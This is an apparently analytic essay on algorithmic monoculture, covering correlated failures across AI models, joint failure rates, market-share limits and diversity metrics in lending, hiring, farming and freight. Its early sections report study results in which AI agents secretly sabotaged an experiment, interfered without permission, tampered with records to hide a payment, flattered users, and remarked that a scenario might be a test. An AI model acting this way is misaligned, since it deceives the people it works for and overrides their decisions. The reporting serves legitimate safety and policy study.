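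The rates do not measure how often two models would misbehave in the same situation. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 would both misbehave in about 23% of cases if one model's misconduct were independent of the other's, but given their rates, the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 36%. Zhang and colleagues found that no two models were vulnerable to the same threats to the same degree. Still, threats to an agent's survival or goals tended to provoke more misconduct than other threats, so different models may share some triggers.

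Rankings also change with the type of misconduct. Lynch and colleagues ran two fictional scenarios 20 times with each model. In one, an AI company was about to run an experiment that the agent had objected to. In the other, a founder asked the agent to help close a company in a way that concealed a payment to himself. The table gives results for some of the models.

| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Interfered but told the team | Tampered with company records |
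|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Almost all the secret sabotage came from one model, so a second developer's model would have been a useful check on it. All 12 models in that scenario, from six developers, interfered without permission, so changing developers would have changed only how often this happened. Some models seem too obedient and others too ready to act on their own judgement. Grok 4.3 rarely interfered with the experiment but nearly always helped to hide the payment, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the opposite. Claude Opus 4.7 did fairly little of either, so a developer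 need not accept one fault to avoid the other.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because 20 runs is a small sample and they had adjusted the scenarios to get a reaction from particular models. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output included a remark that the scenario might be a test. This was more often than for any other model, so its behaviour there may not be typical.

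Flattery varied as much within one developer's range as between developers when Anthropic tested 2025-era models with Petri, its tool for auditing behaviour. On a scale where lower is better, Claude Opus 3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest for flattering users, at nearly 0.04, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, at about 0.007. A buyer worried about flattery might have gained more from using a newer Claude model than from adding a Gemini model.

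### One unsafe model or all of them

Using more developers makes it less likely that every model is unsafe but more likely that at least one is. Suppose each model has a chance p of having a dangerous tendency that nobody has noticed. For n independent models, the chance that all of them have it is

p^n

and the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Correlation moves both chances back towards p. In a simple case, all the models share the same fate with a probability equal to the correlation, and are otherwise independent. The chance that all are unsafe is then

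correlation × p + (1 − correlation) × p^n

The chance that at least one is unsafe mixes p and 1 − (1 − p)^n in the same proportions. With p = 10%, the results are:

| Models in use | Correlation | All unsafe | At least one unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5% | 25% |
| 5 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

With five models, the average number of unsafe ones is 0.5 regardless of how correlated they are. Diversity changes only how likely they are to be unsafe together. Other patterns with the same correlation would give somewhat different figures.

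The chance that at least one model is unsafe matters most when a single agent can do serious damage, for example by leaking a customer database or deleting records that have no backup. It also matters when criminals can choose which model to use, because they need only one that will help them. A rule that brings in more developers could increase the risk of these harms.

The chance that all the models are unsafe matters when one safe model is enough to prevent the harm. If several models monitor an agent and any of them can stop a payment, a fraudulent payment goes through only if they all miss it. The same applies to a borrower who needs only one of several banks to treat her fairly. Other harms require several unsafe models, but not all of them. If an attack succeeded only when agents on at least three of five models took part, the chance would be 0.9% for independent models, 5.4% with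 a correlation of 0.5, and 10% if all five were alike.

A company can partly decide which of these chances it faces. If it gives five models separate access to its payment system, one unsafe model is enough to cause a loss. If it requires all five to approve each payment, the loss happens only if all five fail. The second arrangement costs more and causes delays. If each model independently blocks 5% of harmless payments by mistake, together they will block 23% of them.

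Real models are not equally risky. *AM-Bench* tested models from five developers, and the most recent from each were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Based on their test rates, at least one of these five would misbehave in about 85% of situations like those in the test if they misbehaved independently, and in 62% if their misconduct overlapped as much as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone would misbehave in 0.2%. For harms that one agent can cause by itself, using the safest model everywhere would therefore be far better than using all five.

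That advice depends on knowing which model is safest, and a model can do well on one test and badly on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of misconduct in *AM-Bench*, but it gave the wrong label 82% of the time in the judging experiment. A company that relied on the first result and used the model for everything, including checking its own work, would have no second model to reveal the problem.

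## Choosing models by how differently they behave

A buyer can choose a combination of models by measuring how differently they behave, instead of counting their developers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, cites an experiment in which combining models made code more reliable, but the gain was less than half what it would have been if the models' errors had been independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompt.

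Counting the mistakes that models share requires knowing the right answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tests whether those mistakes can be predicted from responses to ordinary chat prompts, which have no right answer.

### Comparing texts by compressing them

A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If two texts share patterns, the program needs little more space for both than for one. The compression distance between them is

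(size of both together − smaller size alone) / larger size alone

It is close to 0 for near-identical texts and close to 1 for texts that share no patterns. Take three short texts about a loan:

- A: "The bank should refuse this loan because the income is irregular."
- B: "The bank should refuse this loan because the deposit is too small."
- C: "Irregular earnings make the applicant too risky to lend to."

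Suppose texts A, B and C each take up 50 bytes when compressed alone, A and B take up 65 together, and A and C take up 95 together. The distance is (65 − 50) / 50 = 0.3 between A and B, and 0.9 between A and C. A comparison of meaning would rank A closer to C than to B, because A and C give the same reason in different words.

Tieman and Markou collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The compression distance between two responses depends partly on their length and on which characters they contain. To remove this influence, the researchers shuffled the bytes (roughly, the letters and punctuation) of every response, which kept the length and characters but destroyed the order. They used the shuffled copies to predict the distance between each pair of models, then subtracted the prediction from the actual distance. A positive score means that the two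 models' responses differ more than predicted from length and characters alone.

After this correction, models that were further apart shared fewer mistakes than other pairs of similar accuracy, whereas before it they had shared slightly more. Tieman and Markou suggest that vocabulary and formatting have little to do with how models solve problems, so differences in them only obscure the useful signal.

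### What the distance predicted

The same 38 models then answered questions from ten families of benchmarks, five times each. For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou took the comparisons in which at least one model was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They corrected this figure for how often other models' wrong answers matched, since almost every model is prone to some of the same wrong answers.

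Pairs of models with higher scores shared fewer wrong answers on all ten families. The average correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. This modest effect accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. It also depends on the compression program. With gzip, a common one, the correlation was −0.07 and could have been due to chance.

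Difference in meaning was a poorer guide to shared wrong answers, with almost no relationship in the main analysis (−0.02). Two stronger methods of measuring meaning showed a weak relationship (about −0.1), but it disappeared once the researchers controlled for the compression score. This matters for regulators because *Artificial Hivemind* and similar studies measure how alike models are by comparing what their responses mean.

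Tieman and Markou also tried PhyloLM, a method that uses the first few characters of models' output to infer how closely the models are related. The distances it calculated between models did not predict shared errors among the 30 models they could still test. However, PhyloLM works best with models that simply continue a text, and most developers now offer only chat versions.

To see whether the score could help a buyer, they scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models. They then compared the 200 most varied groups with other groups of similar accuracy. An answer counted as a group's decision if at least three of its models gave it.

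| Result per 100 questions | Groups chosen for difference | Groups of similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong answer | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.1 | 15.7 |

The varied groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers. When four models had to agree, the varied groups mostly answered fewer questions. The best single model in a varied group, which the researchers identified using separate questions, was right on 84.7 questions per 100, so a bank that wants one accurate answer would still do better with that model alone. For applicants who face a different model at each bank, the more relevant result is that the varied groups had about 0.4 fewer questions per 100 that all five models got wrong.

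The study covers questions with fixed answers and leaves tests of agents to future work. The gains may also be small because the 38 models were fairly alike, which left little variety to select from.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) offers similar evidence from a program that learned how much weight to give each of 15 models when combining their predictions. The program tended to give more weight to models whose errors were unusual (correlation 0.48), but not to more accurate ones (−0.08). With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 could be due to chance.

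### Models that learn from each other's output

Variety among current models could also affect future ones, because developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. Over several generations, this can lead to knowledge collapse, in which models narrow to a small and partly inaccurate set of ideas. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tested whether a group of different models is less prone to this collapse than a single model.

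The researchers made groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 models from identical copies of a small language model, and trained each copy on a separate part of the same text. The total amount of text was the same for every group. In each of ten rounds, the models wrote new text, and the researchers pooled it, shuffled it and divided it among the models for retraining. They then measured how well the models predicted unseen original text.

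The single model did best at first but deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started worst and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four did best. When a larger model was used, the single model deteriorated faster and the group of 16 did best. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round narrowed the gaps between groups but hardly changed which size was best.

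These models were thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones and learned almost entirely from generated text. The models in larger groups also trained on less of that text, which may have slowed their decline, although further tests suggested this was not the whole explanation. The experiment is stronger evidence that variety can slow a collapse than that a collapse will happen. It also measured how well models predict text, so it doesn't show whether variety reduces shared errors in decisions.

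Hodel and West propose three stages of policy. Developers would first disclose more about their systems' aims, training data and outputs. Regulators or researchers would then monitor how similar models are across the market, as an early warning. Finally, governments would reward diversity, for example by subsidising specialised systems that use uncommon data or serve minority communities. Regulators could also limit the dominance of individual models. This order makes sense because governments need to be able to measure diversity before they can sensibly subsidise it.

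### What shared data makes impossible

Choosing among existing models cannot help people missing from every model's training data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) examine this problem mathematically, asking whether a single dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person.

The answer depends on why the models fail. One possible reason is that the data happen to include nobody like that person. If a group makes up a share p of the population, the chance that N randomly chosen records include none of its members is

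(1 − p)^N

The chance that a random sample includes no one from a group that makes up 0.1% of the population is 37% with 1,000 records, 5% with 3,000 and 0.7% with 5,000. If the group is missing, nothing in the data distinguishes its members, and every model trained on those records may wrongly reject them. Adding models trained on the same records does not reduce this risk, because the chance that the group is missing does not depend on the number of models.

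Cohen and colleagues prove that this limit holds for any learning method in the worst case. Bringing the chance that all the models fail a particular person down to γ can require about log(1/γ) times as much data as ordinary accuracy does. Because this factor grows only logarithmically, fresh data can reduce the risk quickly. In the example, each additional 1,000 records cuts it by about 63%.

The other possible reason is chance in the training process, such as the order in which a model sees its examples. Retraining on the same data can then help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for methods that are stable in a particular sense: with the random choices fixed, two different samples of data usually lead to the same decision about a person. Let q be the chance that one model is wrong about the person (below one half), and ρ the most often that two samples may lead to different decisions. The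 chance that k retrained models are all wrong is then at most

(2q + √ρ)^k

This holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible samples. With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and five models, the limit is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, for at least 90% of samples. If all five banks used the same copy, the chance would be 10%.

Such stable methods need so much data that dividing it among the models is usually more practical. Two models trained on separate halves can fail together less often than one model trained on all the data and used twice, even if each is less accurate alone. If the models share a base model, its blind spots can make joint failures more common again. The proofs concern yes-or-no decisions and don't directly describe how developers train language models, but they give a regulator reason to look for separate sources of data as well as separate models. For freelancers, this would mean records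 from lenders that gave them loans.

### What a behavioural rule could require

A rule based on behaviour could limit the joint failure rate directly. For the five banks, the financial supervisor or an independent laboratory would test the products, since no bank can see its competitors' errors. The test cases would be past applications that experienced staff have reassessed. Each product would process them with its bank's usual instructions and settings, and without a list of possible answers to guess from.

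*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring independence again whenever a model changes, which would mean testing before a bank adopts a product and after every model update. Old results soon lose their value anyway. Eight of Tieman and Markou's 38 models were no longer available when they ran a later comparison. Between full tests, a supervisor could use compression scores to look for models that have become more alike, because the scores don't require reassessed cases.

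A bank left to itself may choose the wrong model for the sector. Suppose the test includes 10,000 creditworthy applicants and four banks all wrongly refuse the same 400. The fifth bank is choosing between two models:

| Model | Applicants it wrongly refuses | How many of the 400 it accepts | Refused by all five banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 1,200 | 240 | 160 (1.6%) |
| Z | 800 | 100 | 300 (3.0%) |

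Z is more accurate and would probably earn the bank more, but Y leaves far fewer people unable to get a loan anywhere. The bank would choose Z unless a rule required it to use Y or compensated it for doing so.

### Setting the threshold

A possible starting point is the safety engineering practice of estimating what share of a component's failures have a cause that also disables its backups. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies this idea to AI models that review other AI systems. It cites the range in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, which is roughly 0.5% to 5% for electronic systems of different designs. The share implied by models from seven developers was about ten times higher.

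The table shows the effect of this share when each model is wrong on 10% of cases. It uses the earlier formula for questions that every model gets wrong.

| Share of each model's errors with a common cause | Two models both wrong | Five models all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

A supervisor that adopted the engineering standard immediately might find that no available combination of models passed. It would do better to measure the banks' current joint failure rate first, then set a limit that some realistic combination can meet.

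The test would also have to be large. Suppose the limit on joint failures is 1% and the supervisor tests 2,000 creditworthy applicants. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the supervisor could accept at most 12 joint failures. Five banks with a true rate of 0.5% would pass about 80% of the time.

The banks could pass this test even if the 2,000 applicants included ten seasonal workers and every bank refused all ten. To catch this, the supervisor would need to add cases from groups that are rare in past data and set a separate limit for each group.

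### Gaming and access

A developer could probably raise its compression score by having its model write in an unusual style, without correcting any mistakes. Tieman and Markou studied models that nobody had tuned to this measure, so its predictions might not hold once companies had a reason to manipulate it. The score is therefore more useful for choosing what to test than as a pass-or-fail standard.

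A bank could meet a limit on error correlation alone by adding an inaccurate model, much as the open-weight judges had a low correlation with the leading ones. The joint failure rate is harder to manipulate, because it falls only when at least one model is right where the others are wrong. But a bank could reduce wrongful refusals to zero by approving everyone, so the rule would also have to limit bad loans. A bank could also pass with a varied set of models and then send nearly every application to one of them, so the supervisor would have to test the decisions the bank actually makes.

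*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), a paper on AI in financial markets, proposes that large financial firms report a "model diversity ratio" alongside their other measures of risk. It warns that measuring similarity in real time would require access to the inner workings of private models. A supervisor that compared only the models' answers would not need this access, but it would need the right to run the tests, and banks' contracts with their suppliers would have to allow them. Because past applications contain personal data, each bank could run them on its own systems and send the supervisor only the decisions.

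### When a diversity test makes models alike

A required test could make models more alike, because developers that sell to banks would train their models to pass it. Shared benchmarks may already have this effect. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* adds that detailed diversity rules could reduce variety by narrowing which algorithms firms may use.

A supervisor could reduce this risk by keeping the cases secret, replacing them regularly and leaving banks free to choose their methods. Where possible, it should also use cases with a known outcome, such as loans that borrowers repaid, rather than rely on staff opinion. People whom every bank refused have no known outcome, but a few banks could lend small amounts to a random sample of them and record who repays.

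Publishing a list of approved model combinations would be a mistake, because banks would tend to choose the safest-looking one and once again make the same decisions as one another. The supervisor could instead publish the kinds of applicants that every bank still misjudges. A lender or developer that learned to judge them correctly would gain customers and reduce joint failures.

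## A legal limit on one algorithm's share of a sector

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Creel and Hellman proposed banning any one company or algorithm from dominating hiring or lending. Such a ban would be easier to enforce than a limit on joint failures, because a regulator would only need to know who uses which algorithm.

### Being refused everywhere

Creel and Hellman begin with the common complaint that algorithms make arbitrary decisions. They call a decision arbitrary if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims, as when a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces. They argue that one such decision usually doesn't wrong the applicant, because employers have no general duty to hire sensibly and the next manager will have different quirks.

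When one algorithm replaces a thousand managers, its quirks apply everywhere, and a person can lose many important opportunities for no good reason. Creel and Hellman note that over a third of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies, used the same product, HireVue, to screen candidates. They think exclusion on this scale needs a justification. There is a weak justification if the algorithm is accurate, because it at least helps the employer, but none if it is arbitrary.

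Ordinary fairness tests can miss the problem, because an algorithm may be equally accurate for men and women, and for every racial group, yet misjudge the same individuals each time they apply.

Creel and Hellman want to make decisions less uniform across a sector, not to make each algorithm less arbitrary. Their argument also applies to different algorithms built on the same data, but a limit on each algorithm's share would not affect those algorithms.

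### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Monoculture can also harm the firms that adopt it. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's mathematical model, two firms hire in random order, each choosing one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm, which would give both firms the same ranking.

In a simplified example of how this can go wrong, one of three candidates is excellent and the other two are ordinary. Each firm's private evaluator ranks her first half the time and last the other half, independently of the other firm's. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time and last otherwise.

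If both firms use the algorithm and it ranks her last, they hire the two ordinary candidates. With private evaluators, the second firm may notice her after the first misses her, so one of them hires her 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the time.

| Ranking used | Firm 1 hires her | Firm 2 hires her | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both private | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Firm 1 algorithm, firm 2 private | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
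| Both algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. Adopting it raises a firm's chance of hiring the candidate from 37.5% to 52.5% if its rival uses a private evaluator, and from 32.5% to 35% if its rival uses the algorithm. Both firms therefore adopt it and end up worse off, each with a 35% chance instead of the 37.5% it had when neither used the algorithm.

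Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the private evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm would have this effect, provided two conditions hold:

- When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the candidate at the top of a ranking is better on average than the one in second place.
- The firm that hires second gets a better candidate if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

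Several standard models of ranking errors meet these conditions, but some do not. In one that does not, sharing a ranking does no harm. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

The losses can be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates, the firms' combined result was about 4% worse than with private evaluators. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551.

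In the simplified example, a rule that let only one firm use the algorithm would raise the chance that someone hires the excellent candidate from 70%, when both firms use it, to 85%. But the other firm would do worse than before the algorithm existed, so the regulator would have to decide which firm loses out. The gain also depends on the algorithm and the private evaluator making independent errors. If the evaluator missed her every time the algorithm did, the chance would stay at 70%.

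### Hedden and Raghavan's reply on exclusion

Hedden and Raghavan's main reply is that monoculture leaves no more people jobless when the number of jobs is fixed. They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms that hire one after the other. If the firms share an algorithm, it can rank the candidates in six ways, two of which leave a given candidate without a job. If the firms use separate algorithms, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and she is left without a job in 12 of them. Her risk is one in three in both cases.

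A critic might answer that monoculture makes it more likely that nobody from a particular group is hired. Suppose 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. A single algorithm might be biased enough to rank all ten members of some group at the bottom, but 90 separate algorithms are much less likely to all do so. Hedden and Raghavan point out that with separate algorithms, people can end up without a job even if no algorithm ranks them at the bottom. Someone whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different first choice.

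Whether a shared algorithm or separate ones pose more risk to groups therefore depends on how biased the algorithms are. If each one is extremely biased against some group, sharing any of them guarantees that a group is excluded. If none is that biased, a shared algorithm cannot exclude a whole group, but separate ones still could. Discrimination may also be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in ninety.

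Another worry is that a shared algorithm would leave the same people jobless every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms can do this too. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its top choice, so B is jobless. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is jobless again. With a shared algorithm, a change in who is ranked last would change who goes without a job.

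These arguments concern who gets a job, but Creel also cares about who gets considered. The number of people interviewed is not fixed, because ten firms can all interview the same person or ten different people. In the simulated hiring market described earlier, many more applicants got no interview anywhere when all firms shared a model. A share limit could therefore spread interviews more widely even if it did not reduce unemployment. Hedden and Raghavan accept that an interview can provide practice and encouragement, but think an interview that doesn't lead to a job is usually worth little.

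### The information that monoculture loses

Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about lost information more convincing. When firms share an algorithm, the market gets only one assessment of each candidate instead of several independent ones.

In one simulation, different numbers of firms chose among 1,000 candidates. Firms made better hires with separate algorithms than with a single shared one, but they did slightly better still when they all used the average of the separate algorithms' scores. With five firms, for example, averaging five independent scores reduces the typical error from 0.5 to 0.22 on the simulation's scale, because each firm benefits from all five scores instead of only its own.

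The simulation assumed that the algorithms' errors were independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging five scores would reduce the typical error only to 0.39. Hedden and Raghavan make the same general point, which weakens the case for using separate algorithms and for combining them.

It is also unclear who would build the combined algorithm. One firm may use a personality test and another social media, and collecting both for every candidate might cost more than it is worth. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help, because a firm can find and hire good candidates whom the shared algorithm misses. They cite a result that, when firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the overall outcome is at least half as good as the best possible, which still allows a substantial loss.

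Perhaps the strongest objection, in their view, concerns learning over time. If the first few recruiters on a hiring platform scroll past someone's profile, the platform may stop showing it and never collect the evidence that would reveal the mistake. In their simulations, people repeatedly chose whichever of two options had the better record so far. The group failed to discover the better option more often when everyone shared the same records. With separate records, some groups kept trying an option that others had given up on.

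Pooling all the information also reduces experimentation, which makes the combined algorithm less attractive. The algorithm could deliberately try candidates it is uncertain about, but each employer would prefer that others take the risk. A share limit could help if algorithm suppliers keep separate records.

### Loans, benefits and accidents

The reply on exclusion is weaker for lending, where the number of places isn't fixed. But separate algorithms help both creditworthy people and people who will not repay, since each person needs only one bank to accept them. Suppose 900 creditworthy and 100 uncreditworthy people each apply to up to five banks, stopping when one accepts them. Each bank wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants and wrongly accepts 10% of uncreditworthy ones. In the middle row of the table, the banks all make the same decision on a random half of the applicants and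 err independently on the rest.

| Banks' errors | Creditworthy people who get a loan | Uncreditworthy people who get a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 810 | 10 |
| Half shared | 855 | 25 |
| Independent | 900 | 41 |

Compared with fully shared errors, independent errors bring 90 more good loans and 31 more bad ones. If a bad loan costs more than about three times what a good loan earns, the banks lose money on the change. This is quite likely, because a default can cost a bank much of the sum it lent, while a good loan earns only interest. The banks might then lend more strictly, which would take away some of the benefit to freelancers, so a regulator would have to track both good and bad loans.

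A share limit does little for people who cannot choose which institution decides their case. Someone claiming a state benefit usually has to apply to one agency, so other models used by agencies elsewhere don't help her.

The reply also doesn't apply to safety. If one candidate is turned down for a job, another gets it, but an accident at one hospital doesn't prevent an accident at the next. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to manage their intensive care, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given week. On average one hospital fails per week, whether or not they share a model. If their failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail in the same week is less than one in a million. If they share a model that fails everywhere at once, there is a 1% chance each week that all 100 fail. Neighbouring hospitals can take in patients when one hospital fails, but none would be able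 to if they all failed together.

### How much a share limit would change

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) makes it possible to estimate the effect of a share limit on correlation. In a sector with many users, the HHI is also the chance that two randomly chosen users have the same model. The average error correlation between two users is therefore

(same-model correlation × HHI) + (cross-model correlation × (1 − HHI))

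The earlier study, in which 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, measured a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from different models. If three models have shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, the HHI is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. The average correlation is then 0.906 × 0.54 + 0.591 × 0.46 = 0.76.

| Market shares | HHI | Average correlation, as measured | Average correlation if different models erred independently |
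|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Three equal shares | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Ten equal shares | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.09 |

A limit that cut the largest share from 70% to a third would reduce the correlation only from 0.76 to 0.70. The correlation could not fall below 0.591, however many models there were. If different models' errors were independent, the same limit would reduce the correlation from 0.49 to 0.30.

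Making the models less alike could achieve as much as the limit. If the cross-model correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.45, the average would be 0.70 even with shares of 70%, 20% and 10%. These figures are only illustrative because they come from small models and one kind of question.

A share limit can help an individual applicant more than this average suggests. Suppose a freelancer applies to five randomly chosen banks, and the leading model scores her incorrectly while the other two score her correctly. If the leading model has a 70% share, the chance that all five banks use it is 17% (0.7 to the fifth power). If the three models have equal shares, the chance is 0.4%. The limit makes no difference to her if all three models score her incorrectly.

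### What the law would have to define

Legislators would have to decide what counts as one algorithm. If the limit applied to software companies, three companies reselling the same developer's model could each have a third of the market and comply. If it applied to the underlying model, the regulator would have to decide whether two adapted versions of an open-weight model count as one.

The effect of a limit also depends on how market share is measured. If a single bank made 60% of a country's loans with its own software, a 50% limit on any one model's share of decisions would force the bank to use a second model or shrink, but a limit on the number of banks using a model would not affect it. The limit would also have to be low enough to restrict widely used models. HireVue's presence at a third of the largest US companies would not by itself have exceeded a 50% limit.

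A limit could also raise prices. A developer that has reached its maximum share gains nothing from attracting more customers, so it has less reason to keep its price low. Competition authorities might therefore have to monitor that developer's prices.

### When a less accurate second model is worth using

A share limit would make some users switch to a less accurate model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, Belgaid (2026) calculates when this is worthwhile for farms that use models to decide how much fertilizer to apply.

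In Belgaid's mathematical model, a farm that uses too much or too little of an input such as nitrogen causes two kinds of harm. The farm bears the first itself. The second depends on the average error across all farms, for example when many use too much nitrogen in the same season and pollute the water. This shared harm rises with the square of the average error, so it quadruples when the average error doubles. Farms that use the same AI model make similar errors, which don't cancel out in the average the way differing errors mostly would.

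Let r₁ and r₂ be the average squared errors of the better and the worse model, and ρ the share of each that is common to all farms using that model. Let λ be the weight of the shared cost relative to the farms' own costs. If a small share x of farms switches to the worse model, their own costs rise by x(r₂ − r₁)/2 and the shared cost falls by about λρr₁x. With many farms, and two models whose common errors are independent, the switch is worthwhile if

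λ > (r₂ − r₁) / (2ρr₁)

For example, if the second model's squared error is 50% larger and a quarter of each model's error is common to both, λ must exceed 0.5 / (2 × 0.25) = 1.

Belgaid applied this to models for five Moroccan cereal crops, assuming that a quarter of the error was common. The threshold ranged from 0.35 for silage maize to 2.34 for irrigated wheat. For silage maize, the second-best model's squared error was about 18% larger than the best model's. For irrigated wheat, it was more than twice as large, so the shared cost would have to matter much more to justify using the second-best model.

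Belgaid then chose the mix of three models that minimised total cost without raising the average squared error by more than 10%. At a high λ of 20, this mix reduced total cost by 11% to 42%, depending on the crop. It still assigned 57% to 92% of the farms to the best model. Giving each model a third of the farms would have raised the average squared error by 23% to 99%. A single share limit for every sector could therefore force many users onto a much worse model.

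The gains shrink when different models share errors. When the models' common errors had a correlation of 0.5, costs fell by only 1% to 16%, and at 0.95 or above there was no real gain. In the earlier calculation, the cross-model correlation was about 65% of the same-model correlation. That much similarity would roughly triple the threshold for two models of nearly equal accuracy.

Belgaid chose illustrative values for the weight of the shared cost, the common part of the error and the correlations rather than measuring them. The models' accuracy is how closely they matched an existing recommendation service, not how well crops grew. The study shows what a regulator would need to measure before setting a limit, but its percentages do not predict what real farms would gain.

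### A diversity ratio for financial firms

Before limiting any algorithm's share of a sector, regulators could require firms to report on the diversity of their models. For example, *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* proposes a "model diversity ratio" for large financial firms. It also suggests that regulators could require variety in these firms' training data, types of model or retraining schedules.

The ratio's usefulness would depend on how regulators defined it. One version is 1 − HHI. In the earlier example, moving from shares of 70%, 20% and 10% to equal thirds would raise it from 0.46 to 0.67. Another version is 1 minus the average error correlation, which would rise only from 0.24 to 0.30. The first version is much easier to calculate, but it would make the sector look far more diverse than its decisions are. Firms' individual ratios could also mislead if all firms used the same mix of models.

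*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* also suggests a tax on pairs of institutions whose trades are too closely correlated. The tax would target behaviour directly, but two funds that both correctly sold a failing company's shares might have to pay it.

The paper attributes its warning that detailed diversity rules could make firms more alike to the Financial Stability Board's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but that report does not discuss diversity mandates. The closest passage is instead about how firms' assessments of risk can become alike if they calibrate their models to similar risk management standards. The warning about diversity rules is plausible, but it is the paper's own argument.

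The Financial Stability Board says firms end up with the same models and data because they copy each other, because few products are good enough, or because a model improves as more people use it. Firms may also rely on the same data without knowing it, because developers don't disclose their sources. A firm that doesn't know those sources could not accurately report how diverse its training data are.

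The 2024 report suggests that transparency requirements and circuit breakers, supported by better data and monitoring, could reduce the harm from correlated behaviour. It also notes that AI could make markets more varied if it helped firms build customised strategies. The board's next report, in October 2025, examined how authorities can monitor AI adoption and reliance on a few suppliers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025).

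### A freight market in which prices pushed back

In some markets, prices undo part of the concentration without a legal limit. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 50 companies that used AI agents to choose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

On the first day, up to 76% of the agents chose the same trucking company. It was the most common first choice for all three developers' models. These choices may have been reasonable, since a company with low prices and a good record appeals to any careful buyer. But 38 loads averaging 16 tons come to about 608 tons, and no trucking company could carry more than about 70 tons a day.

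The favourite had to turn away most of the loads, and its price rose. The simulation raised a company's price by 10% for every 100% by which demand exceeded its capacity. If a company could carry 70 tons and customers asked for 608, its price would rise by about 77% the next day, unless it reached a ceiling. Agents then turned to cheaper companies, including some with no customer ratings. These newcomers completed jobs and earned ratings that came to reflect their true reliability.

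Splitting the agents among the three developers' models had no clearly detectable effect on concentration. The researchers ran each version of the experiment only five to ten times, so they could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that a limit on each developer's share would have helped little here, because all the models tended to choose the same company at the start.

Showing the agents how much capacity each trucking company had left worked much better, reducing concentration by a third and doubling the benefit to the companies sending goods. With two of the developers' models, concentration rose steeply once each agent could choose from more than about ten trucking companies, but Claude's choices did not become more concentrated.

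This correction works only partly in lending. When a popular trucking company is full, its customers have to try others, which then get a chance to prove themselves. A bank that refuses a freelancer can usually find enough other borrowers, so she may never get that chance. She could offer a higher interest rate, but that would help only if the bank's model rated her as somewhat riskier rather than rejecting her outright.
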